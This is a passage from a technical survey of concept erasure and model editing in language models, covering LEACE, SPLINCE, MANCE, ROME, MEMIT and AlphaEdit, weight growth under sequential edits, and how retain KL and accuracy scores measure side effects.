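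Belrose and colleagues also repeated an experiment that tests how much BERT relies on parts of speech by erasing information about them from one layer at a time. INLP had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier could still partly predict the part of speech after INLP. Erasure damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so a researcher who used only INLP would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech.

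### Nonlinear classifiers can still find the concept

In the example with groups A and B, the linear constraint already holds, so LEACE changes nothing. But checking whether the activation is exactly 0 identifies the group every time.

Erased concepts can also be recovered from real representations. The method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) hid gender from one type of nonlinear classifier, but other types could still recover it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti partly recovered protected attributes even after applying methods that fine-tune the whole language model to hide them. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the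 concept in encrypted form.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper limit on the information that can survive perfect erasure. It assumes a finite set of representations, each of which occurs in only one of the groups defined by the concept. An edit that removes all information about the group can then keep at most the information that a representation carries beyond its group. With four equally likely representations, two in each group, that is 1 bit out of 2. Merging each representation in one group with a different one in the other reaches this limit. According to the paper, the limit can probably be reached only if the list of representation probabilities is the same for every group, up to reordering.

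The 1-bit limit measures how much information is lost, not how far the representations move, so a change that destroys as little information as possible can still stop the model from working. Any pairing of the two groups, even a random one, keeps the same amount of information. A new classifier trained on the merged representations could use what is left, but the later layers of the original network probably couldn't, because their weights fit the old representations.

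In practice, nonlinear erasure tends to damage representations more than this. In the same paper's comparison on synthetic data, INLP and LEACE kept most of the useful information but also left a lot of information about the concept. Two nonlinear methods hid the concept but squeezed the representations into a small region. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that the concept became steadily harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions.

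Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, removes nonlinear dependence on the concept in many small steps while trying to keep information about the task. It lost less task information with more capable language models, whose representations separate concepts better. This is consistent with earlier evidence that unlearning does less damage when representations overlap less. However, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) point out in *MANCE* that Obliviator can change a representation's number of dimensions, so that it can't go back into the network. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) seeks to guarantee erasure differently, by training a representation that is independent of the concept but still lets a decoder reconstruct the original when it is also given the concept.

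### Later layers can rebuild it

A network's own layers are nonlinear, so they can also recover a concept after linear erasure. In the example with groups A and B, two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of the activation. This changes the group averages from 0 and 0 to 0 and 1.33, so the next layer can recover the concept linearly again.

Belrose and colleagues respond with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE before every block of a language model. They fit the edits from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. The table gives the prediction loss, in bits per byte of text, after they scrubbed part-of-speech information from some of their models. Random erasure removes as many dimensions as LEACE but chooses them at random. The last column is for a model that ignores context and predicts each piece of text from its overall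 frequency.

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models tested, as expected from its smaller changes. The LEACE paper concludes that language models rely heavily on linear information about parts of speech. But in three of the four Pythia models, LEACE left the model worse at prediction than one that ignores context, so making the smallest possible edit at every layer doesn't guarantee a small change in the output. The random control matches only the number of dimensions removed, not the size of the change, so it's hard to tell how much of the damage came from losing part-of-speech information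 in particular.

At some layers, LEACE also made the activations grow until the calculation failed. An oblique projection can lengthen a representation, for example from (0, 1) to (0.8, 1), and these increases can build up from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising. The mixture still erases the concept linearly, but it no longer makes the smallest change.

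Scrubbing also covers only the points where it edits the activations. Between two edits, a block can still rebuild the concept and use it.

### Correlated information disappears too

Erasing gender can also remove information about professions, because many of them are mostly male or mostly female. Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLINCE, addresses this by requiring Pt = t as well as Pσ = 0, where t is the list of covariances between the activations and a task label, such as the profession. Among the edits that satisfy both constraints, SPLINCE uses the one with the smallest expected squared change.

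Suppose t is (0.4, 0.2) in the two-activation example. LEACE changes it to (0.16, 0.2). SPLINCE keeps it at (0.4, 0.2) by turning each representation into (2x₂, x₂), but the expected squared change is 1.80, which is five times that of LEACE and more than that of the orthogonal projection. If t were (0.4, 0.02), almost in the same direction as σ, the expected squared change would be 369. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE prioritizes the task over keeping the change small, and that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

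They tested SPLINCE on the last layer of three Llama models, with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had one score for how strongly people stereotype it as male and another for how male the word itself is ("waiter" is male, "waitress" is female). They wanted to erase the effect of the stereotype and keep the effect of the word's actual gender. Each figure in the table is the factor by which a one-point increase in a score multiplies the odds that the model continues with "he" instead of "she", so a factor of 1 means no effect.

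| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Actual gender: original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

LEACE and SPLINCE both removed the effect of the stereotype and slightly reversed it. Holstege and colleagues treat a larger effect of actual gender as a better result, and by that standard SPLINCE did better in every model. But if the aim is to leave that effect unchanged, LEACE came closer in both Llama 2 models, and SPLINCE came closer only in Llama 3. SPLINCE changed the effect even though it exactly preserves the covariance that the effect depends on.

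SPLINCE also protects only the information that the user labels, and Avitan and colleagues note that the other concepts worth keeping are usually unknown. Their method, MANCE, assumes that the representations of natural inputs lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. It trains a nonlinear classifier to predict the concept and finds the direction in which moving a representation would most change the prediction. It moves the representation only along the part of that direction in which nearby natural representations vary, and by no more than a fraction of the distance to them. After many steps, with the classifier retrained at intervals, the concept should be hard to recover.

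Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in 119 settings with text and images. They report that it balanced erasing the target concept with preserving others better than comparable edits without the restriction. This supports the idea that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Their strongest version applies LEACE and another simple projection first, then uses MANCE to remove what remains. MANCE does not guarantee that a new classifier will be unable to recover the concept.

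### The weights still hold the knowledge

LEACE changes what later layers receive but not the weights that compute the concept. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) describes this kind of erasure as potentially reversible. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit, just as they could switch off a filter on sparse autoencoder features.

Because LEACE is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, an engineer can merge it into the weight matrix applied to the representation. In the two-activation example, this would change a unit's weights from (1, 1) to (0, 1.8). Nobody could work out the original weights from the new ones alone, but the earlier layers would still compute x₁, and further training might give it a nonzero weight again.

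LEACE also needs a concept label for each training example, so it suits attributes such as gender better than whole subjects. One could label each text as hazardous biology or ordinary and erase that distinction. The two kinds of text would then have the same average representation, but the model could still tell one virus from another and recall different facts about each.

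## Rewriting one weight matrix and protecting its other inputs

LEACE removes one kind of information from every input to a layer. Editing a fact, by contrast, should change the output for one input and leave the outputs for all others unchanged. ROME and its successors solve this problem with similar algebra, but they change the model's weights.

These methods edit the matrix at the end of a feed-forward block and treat it as a store of facts. The activations entering this matrix W form a key vector k, and the output is a value vector v = Wk. In the Llama 3 8B matrix from earlier, a key has 14,336 numbers. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in", the methods take the key at the last token of the subject's name. They then use gradient descent to find a new value for the matrix's output at that position, one that makes the model continue with "Paris". Finally, they must change W so that the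 same key gives the new value. The algebra works for any key in any layer, whether or not the model stores the fact there.

### Deriving the ROME edit

Write Δ for the change to W and r for the new value minus the old one. The edit must satisfy Δk = r, and many matrices do. ROME picks the one that disturbs other keys least on average. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, state the problem as

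minimise E‖Δk′‖² subject to Δk = r,

where k′ is a key drawn at random from ordinary text. This average depends on the ordinary keys only through the matrix C = E[k′k′ᵀ], which records how heavily they use each direction. Researchers often call C the key covariance, although they don't subtract the mean.

Take a single row δ of Δ, which affects one number in the output. Its expected squared disturbance is δCδᵀ, and the constraint fixes δk. At the minimum, no small move that keeps δk fixed can reduce the disturbance, so the gradient, 2Cδᵀ, must point along k. That makes δᵀ a multiple of C⁻¹k, and the constraint determines which multiple. Putting the rows back together gives

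Δ = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

This change has rank one, and the disturbance that remains is ‖r‖² / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

ROME is therefore still minimising a distance between weights. The disturbance equals ‖ΔC^½‖², which is the squared L2 norm of the change after weighting it by the key covariance C. If C were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary squared L2 norm. With any other C, a change of a given size adds more to the disturbance in directions that ordinary keys use heavily than in other directions.

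In a small example, a matrix has two inputs and one output. Its ordinary keys, (10, 1) and (10, −1), occur equally often, so C = diag(100, 1). The edit must raise the output for the key (1, 1) by 1.

| Edit | Change to weights | L2 length | Output change for (10, 1) | Output change for (10, −1) | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest by L2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 25.25 |
| Smallest by weighted distance | (0.0099, 0.990) | 0.99 | 1.09 | −0.89 | 0.99 |

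The weighted edit moves the weights 40% further but causes 96% less disturbance, because it barely changes the first weight, which every ordinary key multiplies by 10.

Even so, the edit changes ordinary outputs by about as much as the output it was meant to change, because two dimensions leave little room to avoid other keys. The quantity kᵀC⁻¹k measures how unusual a key is, and its average over ordinary keys equals the number of dimensions. Rewriting one fact can therefore disturb other outputs much less in a large matrix. In the Llama matrix, whose keys have 14,336 dimensions, editing a key of average kᵀC⁻¹k would typically disturb other outputs by only 1/√14,336, or 0.8%, of the requested change.

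Weighting by C also answers part of the rescaling objection. If an engineer makes the first activation ten times as large and divides its outgoing weight by 10, the first entry of C rises from 100 to 10,000. The equivalent edit to that weight is a tenth of the size, so the disturbance stays the same. As with LEACE, the best edit doesn't depend on how much each number in the output counts.

The formula is exact for a given k, r and C, but the editor estimates C from a sample of text and chooses the new value by a search that may not find the best one. A paraphrase can also produce a slightly different key. In the example, the key (1, 0.8) would get a change of 0.80 instead of 1.

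ROME minimises the average disturbance across keys, so it can change the output for a particular key more than the L2 edit does. For the key (0, 1), ROME's weighted edit changes the output by 0.99, while the L2 edit changes it by 0.5. ROME also measures the disturbance at the matrix's output, and later layers may magnify it or cancel it out.

### MEMIT and conflicting facts

An exact constraint becomes hard to satisfy when there are many facts to write. A language model processes text from left to right, so the key at "Needle" is the same in "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was built in", and the matrix can't map that key to two different values.

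Protecting a key that is merely similar to the edited one can also force a large disturbance. In the two-input example, suppose the output for (1, 1) must rise by 1 while the output for (1, 1.1) stays the same. The only edit that does both is (11, −10), and its disturbance is 12,200.

MEMIT, a 2023 method by the group behind ROME, replaces the constraint with a penalty. If the columns of K are the edited keys and the columns of R are the changes they require, it minimises

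λ₁‖ΔK − R‖² + λ₂E‖Δk′‖²,

and the solution is

Δ = λ₁RKᵀ(λ₁KKᵀ + λ₂C)⁻¹.

With λ₂/λ₁ = 0.1, the two conflicting requests produce the edit (0.009, 0.425), which has a disturbance of only 0.19. But the outputs rise by 0.43 and 0.48 instead of the requested 1 and 0, so MEMIT stores neither fact correctly. Its formula exactly minimizes the weighted sum but doesn't guarantee how closely the outputs match the requests.

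For a single fact, MEMIT makes the ROME edit multiplied by

kᵀC⁻¹k / (λ₂/λ₁ + kᵀC⁻¹k).

The default ratio λ₂/λ₁ is 15,000. If C is an average over keys, a key of average unusualness in the Llama matrix would get only about half the requested change. Yet 98.2% of MEMIT's single edits succeeded when Liu, Zhu and colleagues tried 1,000 on Llama 3 8B. Half the change may often be enough to switch the answer, or the keys of named subjects may be much more unusual than average.

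Raising λ₂ reduces the disturbance, but *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual locality scores are only weakly related to the strength of this penalty.

### AlphaEdit and unused directions

AlphaEdit allows changes only in directions that the protected keys don't use. If P is the projection onto those directions, every edit has the form ΔP, and the output for a protected key doesn't change. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that ROME and AlphaEdit are opposite limits of MEMIT. MEMIT becomes ROME as λ₁ grows without limit, which enforces the new facts exactly, and becomes AlphaEdit as λ₂ grows without limit, which preserves the outputs for the old keys exactly.

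The AlphaEdit limit is useful only if some directions are unused. The proof assumes that the protected keys are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than dimensions. Keys from a large and varied sample of text would probably use every direction at least slightly. In the two-input example, the ordinary keys use both directions, so an infinite λ₂ would shrink the edit to zero. When every direction is used, an editor has to treat lightly used directions as unused, which makes the protection only approximate.

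The implemented version also adds a small term μ to keep the calculation stable, so it doesn't quite reach the requested value. The table compares the methods on the original request, which was to raise the output for (1, 1) by 1. For AlphaEdit, the table treats the second direction as unused.

| Method | Change to weights | Output change for (1, 1) | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | (0.0099, 0.990) | 1 | 0.99 |
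| MEMIT, λ₂/λ₁ = 0.1 | (0.0090, 0.901) | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| AlphaEdit, μ = 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit, μ = 0.1 | (0, 0.909) | 0.91 | 0.83 |

All of them put nearly the whole change on the second weight, so the choice among them makes little difference for one fact and a C this lopsided.

### Two small edits that make a larger one

The choice matters more when facts arrive one at a time, as they would if someone kept a deployed model up to date. Suppose C is the identity matrix and both weights start at zero. The first fact requires an output of 1 for the key (1, 0), and the second requires an output of 1 for the key (0.6, 0.8).

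| Stage | Weights | L2 distance from start | Output for first fact | Output for second fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first edit | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| After the smallest second edit | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1 |
| One joint edit for both facts | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1 | 1 |

Each edit in the sequence is the smallest that satisfies its own constraint, but together they move the weights further than the joint edit does, and the second edit makes the output for the first fact wrong. Reaching the joint solution from (1, 0) would take a second edit of (0, 0.5). That edit is longer than the smallest second edit (0.5 compared with 0.4), but it leaves the output for the first fact unchanged.

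### Collapse after many edits

Over thousands of edits, these errors can ruin a model. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) reports results on ZsRE with Llama 3.1 8B, using a score that combines success on the edited questions, paraphrases and unrelated questions, with a maximum of 1. ROME scored only 0.03 after 100 edits. AlphaEdit scored 0.82 after 2,000 edits and 0.08 after 10,000. *HoReN* proposes a rival method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, but other groups report similar failures.

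Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran longer tests on CounterFact, applying one edit at a time. They define collapse as the first checkpoint where a similar combined score is 60 or less out of 100. A model choosing at random between the old and new answers would score about 50, so 60 is close to complete failure.

The table shows the number of edits at collapse, with and without norm anchoring, the proposed remedy. PRUNE restrains each weight change by suppressing its most extreme directions, and RECT does so by discarding its smallest entries.

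| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, anchored | GPT-J | GPT-J, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | none in 20,877 | 17,000 | none in 20,877 |

On Llama, limiting the size of each change did not delay collapse. Thousands of small changes can still add up to a large one.

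How many edits a method can make before it collapses also depends heavily on the model. AlphaEdit took four times as many edits to collapse on GPT-J as on Llama. After all 19,086 ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the new answer to 97% of the edited questions, slightly more than with anchoring.

### How the weights grow

Liu, Zhu and colleagues trace much of the collapse to growth in the weights. For an exact edit with C equal to the identity matrix, they derive the recursion

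‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²,

where Wₙ is the matrix after n edits. It follows from expanding ‖Wₙ₋₁ + Δ‖² and using the fact that Wₙ₋₁k is the old value. The second edit in the earlier example replaced an output of 0.6 with 1, so the squared norm rose from 1 to 1 + (1 − 0.36) = 1.64. With any other C, the same recursion holds for the weighted matrix WC^½, provided the key is also rescaled to match.

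An edit therefore enlarges the weights whenever the new value is longer than the old one. The average squared lengths of both values rose roughly in a straight line with ‖W‖², and the line for new values was steeper. Call the slopes s_new and s_old, and let c be the typical size of 1/‖k‖². Apart from a constant term, each edit then multiplies the expected squared norm by

1 + c(s_new − s_old).

This is exponential growth. If the factor were 1.001, the squared norm would be about 2.7 times as large after 1,000 edits and 148 times as large after 5,000. Larger weights make the search produce longer new values, which enlarge the weights further.

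The recursion is exact, but the exponential growth depends on the fitted slopes, which could change outside the observed range. Within that range, the logarithm of the norm rose in nearly a straight line during MEMIT editing.

Norm anchoring breaks the loop by rescaling every new value to the typical length of new values on the original model. If the old value is longer than this, the edit shrinks the weights instead of enlarging them. Anchoring didn't make individual edits less effective. On 1,000 separate edits, each starting from the original Llama model, MEMIT's combined score was 88.5 without anchoring and 89.2 with it. Anchors between 4.64 and 5.95 gave scores within a point of each other after 4,000 edits, so the exact length hardly matters.

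Anchoring changes only the length of the values, so the delay in collapse is good evidence that their growth causes much of the damage. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also sorted 4,000 facts by the size of the change MEMIT would write for each on the original model. After 1,500 edits, AlphaEdit scored 82.8 when the smallest changes came first and 54.7 when the largest did. However, facts that need large changes may also be harder to edit for other reasons.

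Weight growth can't explain every collapse. Anchored MEMIT still collapsed on Llama after 1,500 edits, even though the theory predicts that anchoring keeps the weight norm bounded. New facts can overwrite old ones even when the weights stay at a normal size.

### Making a sequence equal a joint edit

Liu, Liu and colleagues deal with the overwriting directly. The joint MEMIT solution depends on the edited facts only through two sums:

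A = λ₂C + λ₁Σkkᵀ and B = λ₁Σrkᵀ.

The best joint change is BA⁻¹. When a new fact arrives, the editor adds one term to each of the sums A and B and recalculates the change from the original weights. The result is the same matrix as if all the facts had arrived together, and the storage needed doesn't grow with the number of facts.

The same result can be written as a step from the previous total change Δ:

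Δ_next = Δ + λ₁(r − Δk)kᵀA⁻¹.

This rule differs from repeating MEMIT in two ways. A now includes the keys of earlier edits, so it protects them along with the ordinary keys. The step also subtracts Δk, the part of the required change that earlier edits have already made, because r is the difference between the new value and the original matrix's output. In the example with two facts, the rule approaches the joint solution (1, 0.5) as λ₂ approaches zero.

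The paper proves upper limits on how much the norm of the weights can grow over t edits. For repeated MEMIT, the limit is proportional to t. If the method protects earlier keys but doesn't subtract Δk, the limit is proportional to 1 + ln t, which is about 10 after 10,000 edits. For the joint solution, the limit is constant.

These limits assume that r never exceeds a fixed size, which rules out the feedback that produces exponential growth. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that r can grow with the weights as a model nears collapse. Their example of linear growth also requires the same further change to the same key at every step. If every step instead targeted the same fixed value for that key, the required change would shrink each time and the growth would stop.

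The logarithmic and constant limits also assume that the keys edited so far cover every direction. For the Llama matrix, this is impossible before 14,336 edits, and the experiments stop at 10,000. The ordinary keys in A can supply the missing directions, but then the proof no longer clearly separates the three methods over that range.

The experiments are more persuasive. After 6,000 CounterFact edits with the joint-equivalent version of MEMIT, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 96.4% of the edited prompts. Of the six other weight-changing methods compared, the best reached 64.6% and the other five scored zero. The joint-equivalent version also had the smallest total weight change and disturbed ordinary keys the least.

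Rounding errors can undo much of this advantage. The table gives success rates on Qwen3-8B after 10,000 edits. With exact arithmetic, all three sequential versions would match the joint edit.

| Calculation | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| One joint edit | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Sequence, recalculated from the original weights | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Sequence, weights updated step by step | 88.2% | 88.1% |
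| Sequence, weights and A⁻¹ both updated step by step | 81.2% | 83.9% |

The least accurate version is also the fastest, taking about 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, compared with 15 to 18 hours for MEMIT, AlphaEdit and a method related to ROME. The version that matches the joint edit has to invert the matrix A again after every fact.

A joint edit also causes damage. On CounterFact, the success rate of the most accurate sequence fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000. The norm of the first edited matrix rose from 170 to 212 over the same range, although its growth slowed. With each extra fact, a matrix of fixed size has to store more, and the penalty resolves more conflicts by compromise.

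The equivalence also covers only a single layer, or several layers that the editor treats independently. Standard MEMIT spreads each change over several layers, and editing an early layer alters the keys that reach later ones. When Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this version on Qwen3-8B, the joint edit had a success rate of 92.1% on CounterFact. Sequential editing reached 89.7% when it took its new values from the original model and 93.8% when it took them from the model as edited so far. On ZsRE, the figures were 91.3%, 88.8% and 98.3%, in the same order. The joint edit is optimal for each matrix when its keys are held fixed, but it was not the most successful edit of the whole model.

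## Change in outputs on retained data

A small disturbance to one matrix doesn't guarantee a small change in what the model writes. Retain KL compares only the model's outputs before and after the change. It is the average of KL(p₀‖p) over retained prompts, where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and changed models give to every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

Rescaling a unit or swapping two units leaves retain KL at zero, because neither changes the outputs. But retain KL covers only the prompts it is averaged over, and papers calculate it in quite different ways.

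### Choices within retain KL

KL divergence depends on which model comes first. Putting the original model first gives a lot of weight to lost answers but can give little weight to unwanted new ones. For example, an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris might also make the model slightly more likely to place other landmarks there. Suppose that for some landmark the original model gives "Paris" a probability of one in a million and the changed model gives it 5%, with every other answer scaled down proportionally. KL(original‖changed) is then only 0.05, while KL(changed‖original) is 0.49. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NPO, puts the changed model first.

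Evaluators also choose which tokens to compare the models on. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, uses only the last token of each question, just before the answer starts. Averaging over every token of a longer text makes local damage look smaller. If one token in 100 depends on a damaged fact and has a KL of 3, and the others are unaffected, the average is 0.03.

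One can also compute the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole responses. This equals the sum of the expected KLs at each token, provided the preceding tokens are sampled from the model that comes first in the formula. A KL of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over a 500-token response, so readers need to know whether a reported figure is a sum or an average.

The average over prompts can also hide how the damage is distributed. The table compares two models with the same average KL of 0.05. One has a KL of 5 on 1% of prompts and no change on the rest, and the other has a KL of 0.05 on every prompt. If the original model was certain of an answer, a KL of 5 means the answer's probability has fallen to 0.7%, and a KL of 0.05 means it has fallen to 95%.

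| Summary | KL 5 on 1% of prompts | KL 0.05 on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Median KL | 0 | 0.05 |
| Largest KL | 5 | 0.05 |
| Mean of exp(−KL) | 0.990 | 0.951 |

The last row shows the locality score that *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses for models that process both images and text. The score is easy to read because it runs from 0 to 1, but by this measure the first model is better preserved. This is because once a prompt's outputs have changed completely, further damage on that prompt barely lowers the score.

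Which model is preferable depends on the use. A chatbot's owner might accept slightly less confident answers everywhere, but not the complete loss of one topic in a hundred. The largest KL would reveal that loss only if the test included the topic. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none from the damaged 1%. The 95th percentile, which Georgiev and colleagues report for KLoM, would also miss the damage.

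### From weight changes to output changes

Ordinary weight distances treat every weight as equally important. For a small change Δ to the weights, the KL itself determines how much importance each one should get. When Δ is zero, so is the KL. The part of the KL that is proportional to Δ also vanishes, because the probabilities always sum to one, so whatever some outcomes gain, others lose. The largest remaining part is quadratic:

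KL(p₀‖p) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F = E[ggᵀ].

Here g is the gradient of an outcome's log-probability with respect to the weights, and the average is over retained prompts and over outcomes sampled from the original model. F is the Fisher information matrix. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly each weight affects the outputs, and the other entries measure how the effects of two weights overlap.

The simplest example is a model that answers yes or no. It outputs a single number z, the logit, which sets the probability of "yes" to p = 1/(1 + e^−z). In this case F is p(1 − p).

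| Logit | Probability of "yes" | F | KL after a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.00125 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.000033 |

The same step changes the KL about 38 times less when the model is already confident. This is why the damage from a large weight change depends on its direction and can be very small.

The approximation is accurate only for small changes. If the logit falls from 5 to 0, the formula gives a KL of 0.08, but the true value is 0.65. This is because the output becomes more sensitive to the logit as the model loses confidence, while the formula still uses F from the starting point.

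The score of Li, Zhang and colleagues compares each edited model with the model just before that edit, so it can also fail to show small changes adding up. Suppose 100 edits each raise the logit by 0.1, starting from zero. Every edit scores at least 0.998, but the final model has gone from an even split to answering "yes" more than 99.99% of the time, and it scores only 0.50 against the original model.

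F is also far too large to calculate in full, with 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Many methods keep only the diagonal, which ignores interactions between weights. For example, if z = w₁ + w₂ and z starts at zero, raising both weights by 0.1 gives a KL of about 0.005, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 gives exactly zero. Using only the diagonal gives an estimate of 0.0025 in both cases.

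Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for training a network on a new task without losing performance on an old one, uses this diagonal to penalise weight changes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) note in *RL's Razor* that the method can be seen as an approximate way to minimise KL.

Weighting by F only partly answers the rescaling objection. Suppose z is the product of an incoming weight and an outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves z unchanged, so the true KL is zero, but ½ΔᵀFΔ is about 6.4. The formula gives a value near zero for very small rescalings but not for large ones, because it extrapolates linearly from the effect of a small change.

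### Unlearning steps that protect retained outputs

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, use KL to choose the direction of each unlearning step. Their target is the output of the retrained model. At each step, they look for the weights θ′ that minimise

KL(retrained‖θ′) + (1/α) · ρ(θ, θ′),

where θ is the current set of weights, α is the learning rate and ρ is a penalty for moving.

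If ρ is half the squared L2 distance, the best step approximately combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It also scales the gradient ascent part so that weights move more if they matter to the forget set and less if they matter to the retain set. Huang and colleagues show that many existing methods use some or all of these three components. Plain gradient ascent uses only the first, while SalUn uses a version of all three.

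They then replace the squared distance with the KL divergence between the outputs of θ and θ′ on retained data. This multiplies the forgetting part of the update by H⁻¹, where H measures how sharply the retain loss curves in each direction. In a direction where the retain loss curves 100 times as sharply, the same forgetting gradient produces a step one-hundredth the size. The separate retain-training part disappears because the derivation assumes the model stays close to a minimum of the retain loss. The algebra is similar to ROME's, with H in place of the key covariance.

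Calculating H is as impractical as calculating F. Huang and colleagues avoid it by taking a forgetting step, training for several steps on retained data, and then moving the model part of the way from its starting weights to the weights this training produced. Training on retained data tends to undo changes in the directions that matter for that data and to leave other changes in place.

In one test, a classifier had to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10. The table gives the KL divergence between the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models. The full method also selects which model weights to change and puts more emphasis on examples the model has not yet forgotten.

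| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Forget loss plus retain loss | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| KL-based steps | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Full method | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| SalUn | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Retraining | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The figures for retraining are above zero, presumably because separate retraining runs also differ. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of images, the KL-based steps alone did not bring the model closer to the retrained one, but they raised accuracy on the retained images from 94.1% to 98.9%. They therefore seem to have protected retained behaviour without improving the forgetting. All the experiments used image models, so it's unclear how well these steps would work on language models.

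### What accuracy scores miss

Researchers who edit facts in models mostly measure locality by checking whether the edited model still answers unrelated questions correctly. Liu, Xu and colleagues examine three common versions of this test. In their example, an edit changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the test question is about Mike, who also works at the Illinois institute.

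- Exact-match accuracy counts the answer as correct only if the model generates the reference answer, token for token.
- Comparison accuracy checks that the model still considers the Illinois answer more likely than the Massachusetts one.
- Token accuracy feeds the model the reference answer and counts how many of its tokens the model would have predicted from the ones before.

Exact matching marks a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently. Comparison accuracy can pass a model that now gives a wrong answer, such as that Mike works at a bank. Token accuracy rewards fluency, since almost any model would predict "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts", whatever the question was.

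To see how often this happens, Liu, Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B Instruct before any editing. They sampled 2,000 locality questions from each of two datasets, ZsRE and a version of CounterFact called MCF, and had another language model judge whether Llama's answers agreed with the reference answers.

| Dataset and score | When Llama agreed with the reference | When it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
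| ZsRE, exact match | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ZsRE, token accuracy | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| MCF, exact match | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| MCF, comparison accuracy | 97.6% | 81.2% |

Llama's answers matched the reference on only 33% of the ZsRE questions and 51% of the MCF questions. Most of the ZsRE test therefore checks whether an edit preserved knowledge the model never had. Token accuracy is almost the same whether or not the model knows the answer, so it is a very poor test of whether an edit preserved knowledge.

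They then used MEMIT to write 2,000 MCF facts into the model at once, and repeated the edit with different strengths of the penalty that protects other keys. The last column is the share of unrelated questions for which the model's most likely next token stayed the same.

| Penalty ratio λ₂/λ₁ | Exact match | Comparison accuracy | Retain KL | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.3% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
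| 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 23.8% | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% |
| 15,000 (default) | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 23.1% | 87.2% | 0.539 | 74.3% |
| 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

Retain KL rises from 0.015 to 0.552 between the strongest penalty and the weakest, while comparison accuracy falls only from 89.7% to 87.1%. At the default setting, the edit changes the top token on nearly a quarter of the unrelated questions but lowers comparison accuracy by only 1.6 points. Someone who looked only at accuracy could easily conclude that the edits had almost no side effects.

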